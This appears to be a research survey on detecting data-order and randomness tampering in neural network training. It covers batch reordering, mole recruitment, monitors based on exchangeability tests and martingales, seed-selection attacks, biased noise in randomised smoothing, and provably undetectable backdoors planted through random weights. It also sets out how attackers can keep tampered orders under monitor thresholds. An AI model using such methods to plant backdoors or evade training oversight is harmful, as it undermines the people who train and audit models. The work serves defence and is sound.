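No statistic of single batches can detect pure batch reordering. Let T be any quantity calculated from the contents of one batch, and let the honest sampler produce batches b(1) to b(N). The attacker delivers the same batches in a different order, so the monitor sees the same N values of T, rearranged. Their average, variance, largest value and histogram do not change, and a monitor with a fixed threshold raises exactly as many alarms as it would without the attack. Measuring more quantities doesn't help, because the argument holds for every choice of T.

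The proof covers a single epoch. If an attacker reuses the first epoch's batches in later epochs, the trainer can detect this by storing a fingerprint of the set of examples in each batch and looking for repeats. The attacker can avoid repeats by drawing new batches each epoch, but this also removes most of the damage to the image models. Any remaining evidence is in the order of the batches, which requires different tests.

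### Repeats and gaps

The natural way to check for batch replacement is to count how often each example is used. If the loader samples without replacement, every example should appear exactly once per epoch. This check needs no statistical threshold, because a single unexplained repeat shows that the run departed from its stated procedure.

Some repeats and gaps have ordinary explanations. Dividing 50,000 pictures into batches of 128 leaves 80 over, and many training scripts drop them. PyTorch's sampler for distributed training, by default, repeats a few examples if needed so that every worker receives the same number. An attacker could disguise tampering as routine dropping by leaving out the same 80 pictures every time. Counting how often each picture appears over the whole run would reveal this, because in 100 epochs without tampering a given picture misses 0.16 epochs on average, and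 hardly any picture misses five.

Sampling with replacement makes repeats normal. In an epoch of 50,000 independent draws from 50,000 pictures, about 36.8% of the pictures never appear, 36.8% appear once, 18.4% twice and 8.0% more often. The number of missing pictures varies little between epochs, with a mean of about 18,394 and a standard deviation of 70. Only about one epoch in 18 should include a picture used nine or more times. A large replacement attack would break this pattern, but a small one might not.

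For the order backdoor, Shumailov and colleagues imitated a poisoned batch by sampling 300 random batches of genuine data and keeping the best match. If those candidates came from the whole training set, the chosen batch can be no more extreme on any statistic than the most extreme of 300 honest batches, which is typically about three standard deviations from the mean. Honest batches deviate that far by chance several times in an epoch of 1,563 batches, so class counts and mean pixel values would be poor detectors. Under sampling without replacement, however, substituting a chosen batch of 32 for an honest one leaves about 32 pictures unused and uses about 32 others twice, which an exact count of each picture's uses reveals. The same substitution would be almost undetectable under sampling with replacement, so a trainer who wants to detect small substitutions should sample without replacement.

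The count is accurate only if each example is identified correctly. If it relies on index numbers reported by the loader, a compromised loader can report the right numbers and deliver other pictures. Hashing the pictures themselves avoids this, but random crops change the pixels and therefore the hash, so the trusted code has to hash each picture before augmentation and then apply the augmentation itself.

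### An attack that keeps the classes balanced

In *Mole Recruitment*, Wisdom, Gokhale and colleagues (2023) changed which pictures went into batches without changing the balance of classes. They define moles as the training examples of one class that most resemble another class, such as the cats that a classifier rates most likely to be dogs. They took the 100 strongest moles from one class, added 100 random pictures from every other class, and used this set to further train an already trained network. With ten classes, the set has 1,000 pictures, or two training steps at their batch size of 512.

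Those two steps could reduce a ResNet-18's accuracy on one CIFAR-10 class by more than 50 percentage points. The worst case was dogs, with cats as the moles. Most of the 90 class pairs did little harm, and the average loss was 2.7 points. Accuracy over all classes fell by at most about 5 points.

Class counts in each batch look normal because the batches are balanced by design. But the two batches together are suspiciously balanced. A random draw of 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures contains exactly 100 of every class about once in a trillion attempts. A test only for imbalance would miss this, so it helps to check for too little variation as well as too much. An attacker who knew of the check could easily add some irregularity.

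The concentration of moles would be harder to hide. Suppose the defender ranks all 5,000 cats by how dog-like a reference model finds them, and marks the top 100. An honest batch of 512 should contain about one marked cat, while a batch from the attack should contain about 51. Even if the defender's model agreed with the attacker's on only a quarter of the moles, the attack batch would contain about 13, and fewer than one in ten billion honest batches would contain that many. These numbers are calculated from the published set-up, and Wisdom and colleagues did not test a detector. The defender has to check all 90 ordered pairs of classes because the effect is not symmetrical. Truck moles lowered accuracy on the car class by 50.4 points, but car moles lowered accuracy on the truck class by only 21.2. Wisdom and colleagues discuss filtering moles out of the training set as a defence, but warn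 that such borderline pictures can make a model more robust. Watching for moles that arrive together lets the defender keep the pictures in the data.

Wisdom and colleagues note that shuffling the training data stops the attack. They see the practical threat in continual learning, where a model learns new classes in successive stages and the data can't all be shuffled in advance. In that setting, they picked the moles with CLIP, a public image model, so they did not need access to the victim model. With one method that stores no old pictures, the attacked classes typically lost 48.6% of their accuracy relative to normal training. With methods that keep some old pictures and train on them again, the loss was up to 21%. A monitor for this kind of training has to compare each batch with the data for the current stage, rather than the first stage, because later stages bring different classes.

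### How many false alarms?

A normally distributed statistic falls more than three standard deviations from its mean 0.27% of the time. Training on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs with batches of 128 involves 39,000 full batches, so flagging every batch where one such statistic passes that limit gives about 105 false alarms per run.

Class counts give more false alarms than that because their distribution is skewed, since a batch can have many more than 12.8 pictures of a class but never fewer than zero. The exact probability of a three-standard-deviation count is about 0.4%, or roughly 160 false alarms for one class and 1,600 for all ten. A threshold of five standard deviations would leave about three per run, although the normal approximation predicts only 0.2. It is better to set the alarm using the exact probability of each count.

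A high threshold would still catch crude attacks, because a single-class batch at 34 standard deviations would exceed any reasonable limit. Weaker sorting may never produce such an extreme batch, but it shifts many batches, so the number of moderate alarms in an epoch, or the variance over the epoch, is a better way to detect it.

### Data validation in production

Companies that retrain models on fresh data already run automatic checks on it. In *Data Validation for Machine Learning*, Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues (2019) argued that errors in the input can cancel any gain from better algorithms, and that data deserve the same care as code. Google's approach checks each record against a schema, a list of permitted types and ranges. An order attack passes any such check because every record is genuine. Checks that compare whole distributions are more relevant, but their main weakness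 in practice has been false alarms.

*Moving Fast With Broken Data* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) reports that engineers at Meta first received an alert whenever the share of non-missing values in a column dropped by more than 30%. So many alerts were false that the engineers silenced them and eventually gave up the method. Its replacement, GATE, summarises each day's data with six statistics per column, converts them to distances from the previous week's values, and averages these within groups of correlated columns. It raises an alert when a day's summary is unlike even those of the most similar earlier days.

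On two Instagram datasets, Shankar and colleagues set each method to catch 90% of the days that damaged a model, then measured precision, the share of alerts that were correct. GATE's precision was 2.9 times that of an earlier method on the first dataset and 1.3 times on the second. These ratios are uncertain because each dataset covered only about a month, and the first had between five and ten bad days, depending on how severe a failure had to be to count.

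Precision also depends heavily on how common the problem is. Bad days made up 17% to 59% of the days in those datasets, whereas order tampering is presumably very rare. Suppose one run in 10,000 is tampered with, and a monitor catches 90% of such runs while raising a false alarm in 1% of honest ones. Only about one alarm in 112 would be correct. An alarm should therefore start an inspection, and the monitor needs a far lower false alarm rate than one for everyday bugs.

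Two of the lessons from Meta carry over to batches. An early version of the monitor averaged the deviations of all columns and performed very poorly, because thousands of ordinary values masked the few extreme ones. A single statistic that is off by 15 standard deviations is much more alarming than fifteen statistics that are each off by one. Related statistics also tend to raise alarms together. If pictures of ships are brighter than average, a batch with many ships will shift both the class count and the mean pixel value, and the monitor should treat this as one event.

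*Auto-Validate by-History* (2023) describes a way to measure false alarms on real pipelines at Microsoft. The test gives a detection method a pipeline's past runs, followed by the next real run. Any alarm on that next run counts as false, because the vast majority of production runs are sound. To measure how many faults the method catches, the test replaces the next run with similar but wrong data.

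A monitor for shuffled batches is much easier to test than one for production data. Production data drift from day to day, so nobody knows exactly what a normal day should look like. A fixed training set does not drift, and shuffling a list of index numbers takes almost no computation. The trainer can generate thousands of untampered epochs with a trusted random number generator, count the false alarms, and then insert sorted batches or groups of moles to see which the monitor detects.

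### Planned changes in the mixture

Language models often train on a mixture of web pages, code, mathematics and other sources, and the shares change during the run according to a plan. Suppose a batch contains 1,024 sequences and the plan assigns 20% of them to code. The expected number of code sequences is 205, with a standard deviation of 12.8. If the plan then raises the share to 30%, the expected number becomes 307, eight standard deviations above the old one. The monitor should compare each batch with the declared share for that step, because if it still used the old share, it would raise an alarm at almost every step. Some loaders fill a fixed quota from each source instead of drawing at random. For those loaders, any departure from the quota is an error.

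Correct shares of each source in a batch do not rule out tampering within a source. An attacker could keep code at exactly 20% and still deliver the hardest code first. The monitor should also compare text length and reference loss separately for each source.

Marin's open, four-phase training run of a 32-billion-parameter model shows that a training plan can change for honest reasons. During the cooldown, the team discovered that questions from GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, had entered the training data through a cached bundle. Counting sources would probably not have revealed this, since the team had chosen to use the bundle. The team then ran a new cooldown with cleaner mathematics data and a different shuffling method, because the earlier shuffle had been faulty.

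The faulty shuffle used a linear congruential rule, which in its basic form sends position i to position a·i + c, wrapping around at the end of the data. Neighbouring positions in the new order are always the same distance apart in the old one. If the files on disk follow a regular pattern, the batches can be too uniform or too uneven, depending on how that distance lines up with the pattern. The replacement, a Feistel shuffle, scrambles the position over several rounds, as some ciphers do.

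A monitor that used Marin's original plan would have flagged the new mathematics selection as a departure, but one that accepted any revised plan would also accept an attacker's. The plan should therefore be stored outside the data loader's control, and each revision should include the date, the reason and who approved it.

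## How can the sequence of batches be tested for randomness?

Batch reordering leaves the contents of each batch alone, so a test for it has to use their sequence. An honest shuffle makes this sequence exchangeable, which means that every ordering is equally probable. If x(1) to x(N) are the values of some quantity for the N batches of an epoch, then

P(x(1), …, x(N)) = P(x(π(1)), …, x(π(N)))

for every permutation π. With three batches, each of the six possible orders has a probability of 1/6. Exchangeable values need not be independent. As Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021) note in *Retrain or not retrain*, permuting a dataset guarantees only exchangeability. Once all the easy batches have gone by, for instance, the rest must be hard.

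Tests for randomness have to run on the batches that reach the model, not only on the random number generator. The attack code of Shumailov and colleagues discards the batches produced with a working generator, so testing the generator alone would miss the attack. *One RNG to Rule Them All* (Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi, 2026) found no machine-learning framework that runs a full battery of statistical tests on its generators. The paper's own tool can run such tests during training, but it slows the program considerably.

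### A quantity that does not drift

The training loss of each batch is a poor quantity to test because the model changes from one batch to the next, although it is the most convenient because training already computes it. Suppose honest training lowers the loss over an epoch by just one standard deviation of the differences between batches. The correlation between position and loss is then about −0.28. In an epoch of 391 batches, that is more than five times the spread expected by chance, so the test would raise an alarm even without an attacker.

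A quantity is suitable for the test if its value for a given batch doesn't depend on where the batch falls in the epoch. Class counts, mean brightness and the loss under a frozen reference model all meet this condition. The trainer could also freeze a copy of the model at the start of each epoch and score every example with it. This adds about a third to the computation, but the scores may be closer to the attacker's, because the attack code also ranks the data again each epoch. Scoring the examples before augmentation keeps random crops from adding noise to the scores.

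### Three tests on 391 batches

An epoch of CIFAR-10 in batches of 128 has 391 batches. The last holds only 80 images, so its average reference loss varies more, and a strict test would leave it out. Ranking the batches by this average, from 1 for the lowest to 391 for the highest, allows three simple tests.

The position correlation shows whether the ranks rise or fall through the epoch. If d is the difference between a batch's rank and its position, then

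position correlation = 1 − 6·Σd² / (N(N² − 1)).

In an honest shuffle its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is 1/√(N−1), or 0.051.

The neighbour correlation compares each batch with the next. Writing u(i) for the rank of the batch in position i minus the average rank,

neighbour correlation = Σ u(i)·u(i+1) / Σ u(i)².

Its mean in an honest shuffle is practically 0, and its standard deviation is again about 0.05.

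The runs test labels each batch high or low, depending on whether it is above or below the median, and counts the runs, which are unbroken stretches of one label. Leaving out the median batch gives 195 highs and 195 lows. A random shuffle of these has 196 runs on average, with a standard deviation of 9.9.

| Order | Position correlation | Neighbour correlation | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest shuffle | 0 ± 0.05 | 0 ± 0.05 | 196 ± 10 |
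| Low to high | 1 | 0.99 | 2 |
| High to low | −1 | 0.99 | 2 |
| Oscillating inwards | within 0.004 of 0 | −0.996 | 390 |
| Oscillating outwards | within 0.004 of 0 | −0.996 | 390 |

These values are derived from the published sorting algorithm, not measured during an attack. A test for trend alone would miss both oscillating policies, because hard and easy batches balance out at every stage of the epoch, but the correlation between neighbouring batches detects all four policies.

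The three tests together can still miss some patterns. An order that keeps repeating high, high, low, low has no trend, a neighbour correlation near 0 and 195 runs, which is almost exactly the average for an honest order. Batches two places apart in this order have a correlation of about −0.75, so it is worth calculating the correlation at several distances.

More tests mean more false alarms. Three tests in each of 100 epochs make 300 tests per run, so a limit of three standard deviations would produce a false alarm in roughly half of all runs. A limit of four, which corresponds to correlations of about 0.2, would produce a false alarm in about one run in 50.

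### When the measure is only a proxy

The table assumes that the trainer ranks the batches exactly as the attacker does. As before, ρ is the correlation between the attacker's sorting key and the trainer's measure. If the attacker reorders ready-made batches from low to high, the position correlation drops from 1 to about ρ. Under an oscillating policy, the neighbour correlation shrinks faster, to about −ρ², because the measure is imperfect for both batches in each pair.

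Comparing all the odd-numbered batches with the even-numbered ones works better here, because the oscillating policies put the hard batches in one group and the easy ones in the other. The correlation between a batch's group and the trainer's measure is about 0.87ρ. The figures in brackets below are multiples of the standard deviation expected by chance.

| ρ | Low to high: position | Oscillating: neighbours | Oscillating: odd against even |
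|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 (20) | −1.00 (20) | 0.87 (17) |
| 0.5 | 0.50 (10) | −0.25 (5) | 0.43 (9) |
| 0.3 | 0.30 (6) | −0.09 (2) | 0.26 (5) |
| 0.1 | 0.10 (2) | −0.01 (0.2) | 0.09 (2) |

An attacker could spoil the odd-even comparison by occasionally skipping a step, so that hard batches fall in both groups. This would barely change the correlation between neighbouring batches, so both tests are worth keeping.

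When the trainer has only a weak proxy for the attacker's key, reshuffling is much easier to detect than reordering ready-made batches, because it makes the proxy more accurate for batch averages. The attacker sorts single examples, so each batch holds 128 examples with similar keys, and averaging removes most of the variation in the proxy that is unrelated to the key. A correlation of 0.1 between proxy and key for single examples becomes about 0.75 for batch averages. The position correlation under low-to-high sorting is then also about 0.75, and the neighbour correlation under an oscillating policy is about −0.56.

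### Checking after every batch

A test on a whole epoch gives no result until the epoch ends, and it can miss a short disturbance. The 100 digits that Li and colleagues placed at the front of MNIST would fit into one batch of 128. In an epoch of 469 such batches, one extreme batch at the front shifts the position correlation by only 0.006.

Repeating an ordinary test after every batch produces too many false alarms, because each repetition is another chance for one. A test with a 5% false alarm rate, repeated after each of 100 batches, raises at least one false alarm in more than a third of runs without tampering.

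Conformal test martingales avoid this problem. Vovk (2019) reviews them in *Testing randomness* and notes that all methods then known for testing exchangeability as data arrive were based on them. The idea is to gamble against the claim that the order is random. After the nth batch, the program calculates

p(n) = (L + θ·E) / n,

where L is the number of batches so far with a lower score, E is the number with an equal score, including the new batch itself, and θ is a random number between 0 and 1. If the sequence is exchangeable, these p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1.

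The gambler starts with a capital of 1 and multiplies it after each batch by a factor that depends on p. The bet is fair if the factor averages 1 over evenly spread p-values. One such factor is 1 + (p − 0.5), which pays 1.4 when p is 0.9 and 0.6 when p is 0.1. Under an honest shuffle the expected capital after the next batch equals the present capital, which is what makes the process a martingale. Ville's inequality then limits the chance of ever becoming rich:

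P(capital ever reaches c) ≤ 1/c.

With an alarm at 100, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1%, however often the trainer looks.

Suppose an attacker delivers the batches from low to high, so that each has a higher score than all before it. Setting θ to 0.5 for simplicity, the bet above develops as follows:

| Batch | p | Factor | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
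| 3 | 0.83 | 1.33 | 1.67 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 1.38 | 2.29 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 1.40 | 3.21 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 1.45 | 19.5 |
| 15 | 0.97 | 1.47 | 130 |

The alarm comes at batch 15 of 391. This bet would lose if the batches were sorted from high to low, so Vovk and colleagues use a more cautious strategy called the Simple Jumper. It divides the capital between betting on high p-values, betting on low ones and not betting, and redistributes 1% of the capital at every step. In the same example, its capital reaches 100 at batch 18.

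The Simple Jumper would fail to detect the oscillating policies. When the order oscillates outwards, each new batch is either the hardest or the easiest so far, so p alternates between values near 1 and near 0, and a steady bet on either high or low values loses money. When the order oscillates inwards, each new batch falls in the middle of the earlier ones, so p stays near 0.5 and the capital hardly changes.

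Other bets can exploit these patterns. *Conformal testing* (2021) constructs martingales for sequences of zeros and ones in which each value depends on the one before. Similarly, a trainer could bet on a low p-value after every high one and a high p-value after every low one. A bet against the inward policy could multiply its capital by 1.5 whenever p lies between 0.25 and 0.75, and by 0.5 otherwise. Dividing the starting capital equally among four such bets keeps the guarantee, and the inward policy would still set off the alarm within about 20 batches.

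The choice of score also affects how quickly the test detects a change. Vovk and colleagues trained models to predict the quality of white wines, then switched the incoming data to red wines. With the alarm threshold set at 100, the median delay ranged from 29 to 720 wines, depending on the model and the score. The fastest score was the distance from each wine to the nearest one in the training set, which did not use the quality ratings.

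One reason to bet on p-values instead of the scores themselves is that, according to *Betting on Moments* (2026), a martingale that uses the full data sequence and stays fair under every exchangeable distribution must remain constant, so it can't detect anything. That restriction applies when nobody knows in advance what the data will contain. Someone who trains on a fixed set knows which examples remain in the epoch and can rank each new example among them. Under a random shuffle, these ranks also give independent, evenly spread p-values.

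This helps most at the start of an epoch. The 100 chosen digits can stand out at once if the program compares them with all the digits still to come. They look normal when compared only with earlier digits, because they resemble one another. It is hard for the trainer to find a measure that places every one of them in the top fifth, but such a measure would multiply the capital by at least 1.3 per digit and take it past 100 by the 18th.

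An attack that starts late in training is also harder to detect, because the gambler may have almost no capital left by then. The capital tends to shrink during honest training, since multiplying it by 1.4 and then by 0.6 leaves only 84% of it. Restarting with a capital of 1 at each epoch solves this for attacks that begin at the start of an epoch. If the alarm is then raised only when the capital reaches 10,000, the chance of a false alarm over 100 epochs is at most 1%.

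To detect a change in the middle of an epoch, Vovk and colleagues use CUSUM, which raises an alarm when the capital has grown c-fold since any earlier point. This gives a weaker guarantee, only that the average wait for a false alarm is at least c observations. A run of 100 epochs has 39,100 batches, so c = 100 would be far too low. Setting c to 3.9 million keeps the chance of a false alarm in the whole run to about 1%. The detection delay grows much more slowly than c, because a winning gambler's capital grows exponentially. If the capital grows by a factor of 1.4 per batch, it reaches 100 times its starting value in 14 batches and 3.9 million times in 46.

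### Comparing one epoch with another

A single random shuffle repeated for 100 epochs would usually pass all the tests above, because the order within each epoch looks random. To detect the repetition, the trainer can record each example's position in every epoch and correlate the positions in two epochs. A repeated order gives a correlation of 1, while independent shuffles of 50,000 examples give correlations near 0, with a standard deviation of 0.0045.

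The attacker may instead keep the batches together and change their sequence. Counting the pairs of examples that share a batch in both epochs helps detect this. With batches of 128, two honestly shuffled epochs share about 8,060 such pairs, with a standard deviation of about 90. A single recurring batch adds 8,128. The test still works if the attacker swaps 10 examples out of that batch to avoid an exact match, because the remaining 118 make 6,903 pairs.

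Comparing only successive epochs would miss an attacker who alternates between two orders. The positions for one epoch take up about 200 kilobytes, so a trainer can easily store them for all 100 epochs and compare every pair of epochs.

The trainer can also detect sorting by comparing epochs, without guessing the attacker's sort key. If the attacker sorts single examples from low to high in every epoch, examples with high surrogate loss repeatedly arrive late. The correlation between positions in two epochs then equals the correlation between the surrogate's rankings in those epochs. Even a correlation of 0.1 would be 22 standard deviations from the value expected by chance. For oscillating policies, the trainer can check whether the same examples repeatedly fall in odd-numbered batches.

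Low-to-high reordering of freshly drawn batches leaves a much weaker signal, because each example contributes only 1/128 of its batch's average. If the surrogate's ranking never changed, an example's positions in two epochs would correlate at about 0.008, which is less than two standard deviations from chance. Averaged over the 45 pairs of epochs in a ten-epoch run, the same correlation would be about 12 standard deviations from chance.

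These checks compare epochs, so they don't work for a language model that sees most of its text only once. Honest code can also fail them. If code forms batches from data in a fixed order and only then shuffles, every epoch contains the same batches, just as it does under basic batch reordering. *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (2024), a study of privacy-preserving training, searched public code on GitHub and found about 10,800 files that shuffle the data before forming batches and 290 that shuffle afterwards.

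The study also discusses pipelines that shuffle only within a small buffer. If the files on disk are sorted by class, the classes arrive roughly one after another, and the position correlation for a class count can be large even without tampering. A trainer should therefore correct such a loader before monitoring it, or at least measure how it behaves when nobody interferes.

### LeDoux's experiment with repeated orders

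The strongest evidence that repetition itself can matter comes from LeDoux (March 2026), who trained a two-layer transformer, a small version of the design behind language models, to add modulo 9,973. The training set held 300,000 sums, about 0.3% of all possible ones. LeDoux trained the network four times with the same initial parameters, the same sums and batches of 256, changing only the order of the sums. Each run stopped at 99.5% accuracy on unseen sums or after 5,000 epochs.

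| Order | Same in every epoch? | Epochs | Accuracy on unseen sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted by the first number's remainder on division by 99 | Yes | 487 | 99.5% |
| One random shuffle | Yes | 659 | 99.5% |
| A new random shuffle each time | No | 5,000 | 0.30% |
| Sorted by the answer | Yes | 5,000 | 0.01%, the level of guessing |

The repeated random order succeeded with all six seeds, and the order sorted by remainder succeeded with five. LeDoux ran the other two orders with only one seed. The large gap also depends on how scarce the data were. In an easier version, addition modulo 97 with 26.5% of all sums, fresh shuffling succeeded too, and a repeated random order needed only 9% to 32% fewer epochs than fresh shuffling, depending on a regularisation setting.

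LeDoux expected checks of the data's contents to miss such an effect and looked for it in the gradients. To isolate the effect of order, LeDoux saved the model at the start of an epoch and ran three newly shuffled epochs from there. The average gradient of these three gives the direction that does not depend on order, and the part of the real epoch's gradient outside that direction counts as the effect of order. This part made up 83% to 89% of the gradient in all four runs, whether or not the order repeated.

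LeDoux lists four measures that did differ between the runs. One is the correlation between the gradients of batches up to 50 steps apart. This correlation was by far the largest when the sums were sorted by answer, but LeDoux remarks on how little consistency the repeated random shuffle needed. Another measure is the curvature of the loss along the previous batch's gradient.

The remaining two measures concern Adam, a widely used optimizer that scales each parameter's step according to its recent gradients. LeDoux measured the ratio of the size of Adam's steps to that of plain gradient steps, which began at about 680 in every run. Under fresh shuffling, the ratio soon fell to about 100 and stayed there. Under the two successful orders, it also fell at first, but then rose to 212 for the sorted order and 345 for the random one. When the sums were sorted by answer, it fell to 6. Adam also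 scaled the parameters most unevenly under fresh shuffling, where the standard deviation of the scaling was 10.6 times its mean, compared with 6.6 and 5.7 times for the two successful orders.

These differences may reflect whether a run learned the task more than the order of its data. The ratio rose in the two runs that did learn it, and LeDoux links the rise to gradients shrinking as the model converges, which could also happen in an honest run that succeeds. The honest run in this comparison never learned to generalise, so a fairer test would measure the same quantities on addition modulo 97, where fresh shuffling succeeds. All the detailed measurements come from one seed per order, and LeDoux describes turning them into monitors with known false alarm rates as an open problem. The study has a single author, and no independent replication or published criticism seems to have appeared yet.

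Much simpler checks would have caught all three repeated orders. The positions of the 300,000 sums correlate perfectly from one epoch to the next, whereas random orders would give a correlation near zero, with a standard deviation of 0.002. Sorting by answer is visible even within one epoch, because each batch covers only eight or nine neighbouring answers out of 9,973.

Gradient measures would be more useful against an order that changes every epoch but keeps pushing the model in the same direction. LeDoux fears that such orders could arise without an attacker, when one model chooses the training sequence for a second model and is rewarded in training for the second model's results. None of the four orders in the experiment was of this kind.

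## Can a harmful order pass every statistical test?

A test of randomness compares an order with what honest shuffling would produce. It cannot detect whether someone shuffled honestly a thousand times and kept the order that suited them best. All thousand orders come from a sound random number generator, so the chosen one will usually look random too.

### Choosing among honest shuffles

Suppose a test raises a false alarm on an honest order with probability α, and an attacker tries K seeds. The test can flag the chosen order only if it would flag at least one of the K candidates. By the union bound, the probability of that is no larger than the sum of the separate probabilities:

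P(test flags the chosen order) ≤ α + α + … + α = Kα.

With 1,000 seeds and a false-alarm rate of one in a million, the test catches the attacker at most 0.1% of the time. This bound holds for any test that the trainer fixes in advance, even a secret one that combines many measurements. The actual detection rate is often close to the false-alarm rate, α, and approaches the bound, Kα, only if the test measures the property that the attacker was selecting for.

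If α is 1%, the bound exceeds 1, so it is no use. But an attacker who knows the test can then run it on every candidate and discard those that fail, which removes only about ten in every 1,000.

No order passes every possible test, because someone could always write a test that flags only that order. But the trainer would have to think of that test before seeing the order.

The same bound limits the attacker. If a harmful property turns up in an honest order with probability p, a search through K seeds finds it with probability at most Kp. In the credit-scoring example, the first twenty people are all rich men or poor women in about one shuffle in a million. A search through a few million seeds would probably find such an order, and generating the shuffles takes little compute. But a given batch of 128 CIFAR-10 pictures comes from a single class less than once in 10^127 honest shuffles, so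 no seed search will find one.

A 32-bit seed allows at most 4.3 billion orders, while specifying an arbitrary order of 50,000 examples takes log₂(50,000!), or roughly 708,000, bits. If the outcome the attacker cares about is normally distributed across seeds, trying more seeds improves the best result only slightly, as the table shows.

| Seeds tried | Upper limit on the chance of an alarm, α = one in a million | Expected best result, in standard deviations above the mean |
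|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001% | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 3.9 |
| 4.3 billion | No useful limit | 6.3 |

Sorting 391 batches from low to high gives a position correlation of 1. Searching 1,000 seeds for the steepest slope in one epoch would give a correlation of about 0.16, and searching all 4.3 billion seeds would give only about 0.3. One seed also normally fixes the shuffles for the whole run, so the best correlation among 1,000 seeds, averaged over 100 epochs, would be about 0.016. An attacker who could pick a new seed for every epoch might reach 0.16 each time, but the average over the run would be 32 standard deviations from zero.

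### How much harm can a search find?

A defender can therefore reply that selecting an order gives much less control than composing one, and measurements of accuracy support this. In *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, Picard (2021) trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 seeds. Mean accuracy was 90.02%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points, and the worst seed reached 89.01%, about one point below the mean. In the experiments by Shumailov and colleagues, basic reordering lowered accuracy by 11 to 12 points, and reshuffling left the model close to guessing. Picard also fine-tuned three pretrained networks on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, with 50 seeds each and found standard deviations of about 0.1 points.

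Picard's seeds controlled the initial parameters as well as the data order, so the order alone probably accounts for less than the full spread. The table assumes a normal distribution, which would not account for rare outright failures, though none occurred in the 10,000 runs. If one seed in 1,000 ruined the model, a search through 1,000 seeds would find at least one such seed about 63% of the time.

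Even the small gains may be partly an artefact of the test set. Picard concluded that some seeds are intrinsically better than others, but *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) argues that the differences come almost entirely from the limited size of the test set. Its standard set-up averaged 94.42% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and some seeds exceeded 95%. The study split the test pictures into two halves of 5,000 to check whether seeds that did well on one half also did well on the other. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, cite its correlation between the halves as only 3.1%. An attacker could still use selection to inflate a score on one known test set, but the model would hardly be better on new pictures.

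Le and Cao trained ten small networks on MNIST with different seeds and stopped each one when it reached 99.4% accuracy. They then ran a verifier, a program that tries to prove that no change to a picture below a given size can alter the network's answer. For one size limit, the verifier succeeded on an average of 54.3% of 100 test pictures, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points between seeds. Accuracy varied far less, with a standard deviation of 0.057 points, so someone who wanted a fragile model with normal accuracy would need to try only a few seeds.

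This difference also appeared on other pictures. On MNIST, the correlation between results on the first 50 pictures and the other 50 was above 0.96. On photographs of Mars, which the networks had to check for frost, it was as low as 0.31. Le and Cao did not separate the effect of data order from that of the initial parameters. The verifier also had only five minutes per picture, so it may sometimes have failed because a proof was hard to find rather than because the network was fragile.

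Ganesh and colleagues isolated the effect of data order. The gap they measured between men and women varied widely from run to run, while overall performance was fairly stable. Someone who tried many seeds could therefore find a noticeably more biased model with little loss of accuracy. However, all the runs shared one test set, so some of the gap in a model chosen this way might disappear when it is tested on new people.

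The defender's reply thus holds well for overall accuracy but poorly for properties that vary a lot between honest runs. None of these studies searched seeds for a backdoor. An honest run may respond to a trigger by chance, but the batches chosen by Shumailov and colleagues raised the response from about 11% to 91%. If the response varied as little between seeds as it did between target labels in normal training (a standard deviation of 1.5 points), 3.2 standard deviations would be a rise of only about 5 points.

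Evidence of selection is not evidence of an attack either. *We need to talk about random seeds* (Bethard, 2022) recommends optimising the seed like any other setting. Researchers may also select seeds unintentionally. Picard points out that repeatedly tweaking a model amounts to an implicit search, and that conferences are more likely to accept the lucky results.

### Biased noise and the NIST tests

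A seed search leaves the random number generator unchanged, but an attacker can also tamper with the generator. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson, 2023) describes such an attack on randomised smoothing, a method for measuring how robust a model's answer is. The method adds random noise to an input thousands of times, counts the model's answers, and uses the counts to calculate a radius within which no change to the input should alter the most common answer. The calculation assumes normally distributed noise, and the attack distorts that distribution by changing some of the generator's output. The attack does not involve the order of training data.

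In tests on 500 CIFAR-10 pictures, the strongest version overstated the radius by a factor of up to 81, and more than doubled it for 18% of the pictures compared. A much subtler version overstated it by a factor of up to 18.

The abstract reports that the randomness tests from NIST, the US standards institute, failed to detect the attack, but the detailed results show that detection depends on the amount of data. With a million bits per test, three of NIST's fifteen tests detected every version. The simplest of the three compares the number of ones and zeros. Only 299 of 1,000 bit streams from the subtler version above passed it, whereas at least 980 should pass with a good generator. NIST's recommended minimum for these three tests is 100 bits, but for the two subtlest versions the pass rate did not clearly fall until the tests used more than 100,000.

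Dahiya and colleagues also tested the noise itself, in samples of 5,000 values. These tests detected all the skewed versions, but one mild distortion of another kind passed at NIST's threshold (p = 0.045, above the 0.01 cutoff) even though it overstated some radii sixfold. The researchers recommend testing the distribution an application actually uses, with samples of around 100,000. They consider continuous testing impractical because the NIST suite takes hours to run.

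If tampering with the data order shifts the average of some batch statistic by 0.01 standard deviations, the shift reaches three standard errors after about 90,000 batches. More data will eventually expose a persistent bias like this if the trainer measures the right statistic. It does not help in the same way against a selected seed, because the union bound applies to a test of any length.

### Tampering that no efficient test can find

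*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that some tampered random numbers would pass every practical test, however much data the test used. The proof covers a company that trains a model for a customer, follows the agreed algorithm on the agreed data, and tampers only with the random numbers.

The model uses random Fourier features, which are cosine functions of the input with random weights. Training leaves these weights fixed and adjusts only how the output combines the features. An honest company draws the weights from a normal distribution, while the attacker draws them from a distribution that looks normal but is concentrated in regular bands along a secret direction. Adding a secret vector to any input then flips the sign of practically every feature, which reverses the model's answer.

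| Assumption | Role in the proof |
|---|---|
| Certain lattice problems, such as finding approximately short vectors in a high-dimensional grid, are hard in the worst case | Makes the tampered weights indistinguishable from honest ones |
| The detector's running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size | Rules out unlimited searches for the secret direction |
| The output weights have total length 1, and every valid input has a margin from the decision boundary of at least one over a fixed power of the number of features | Ensures that the secret vector reverses every answer |
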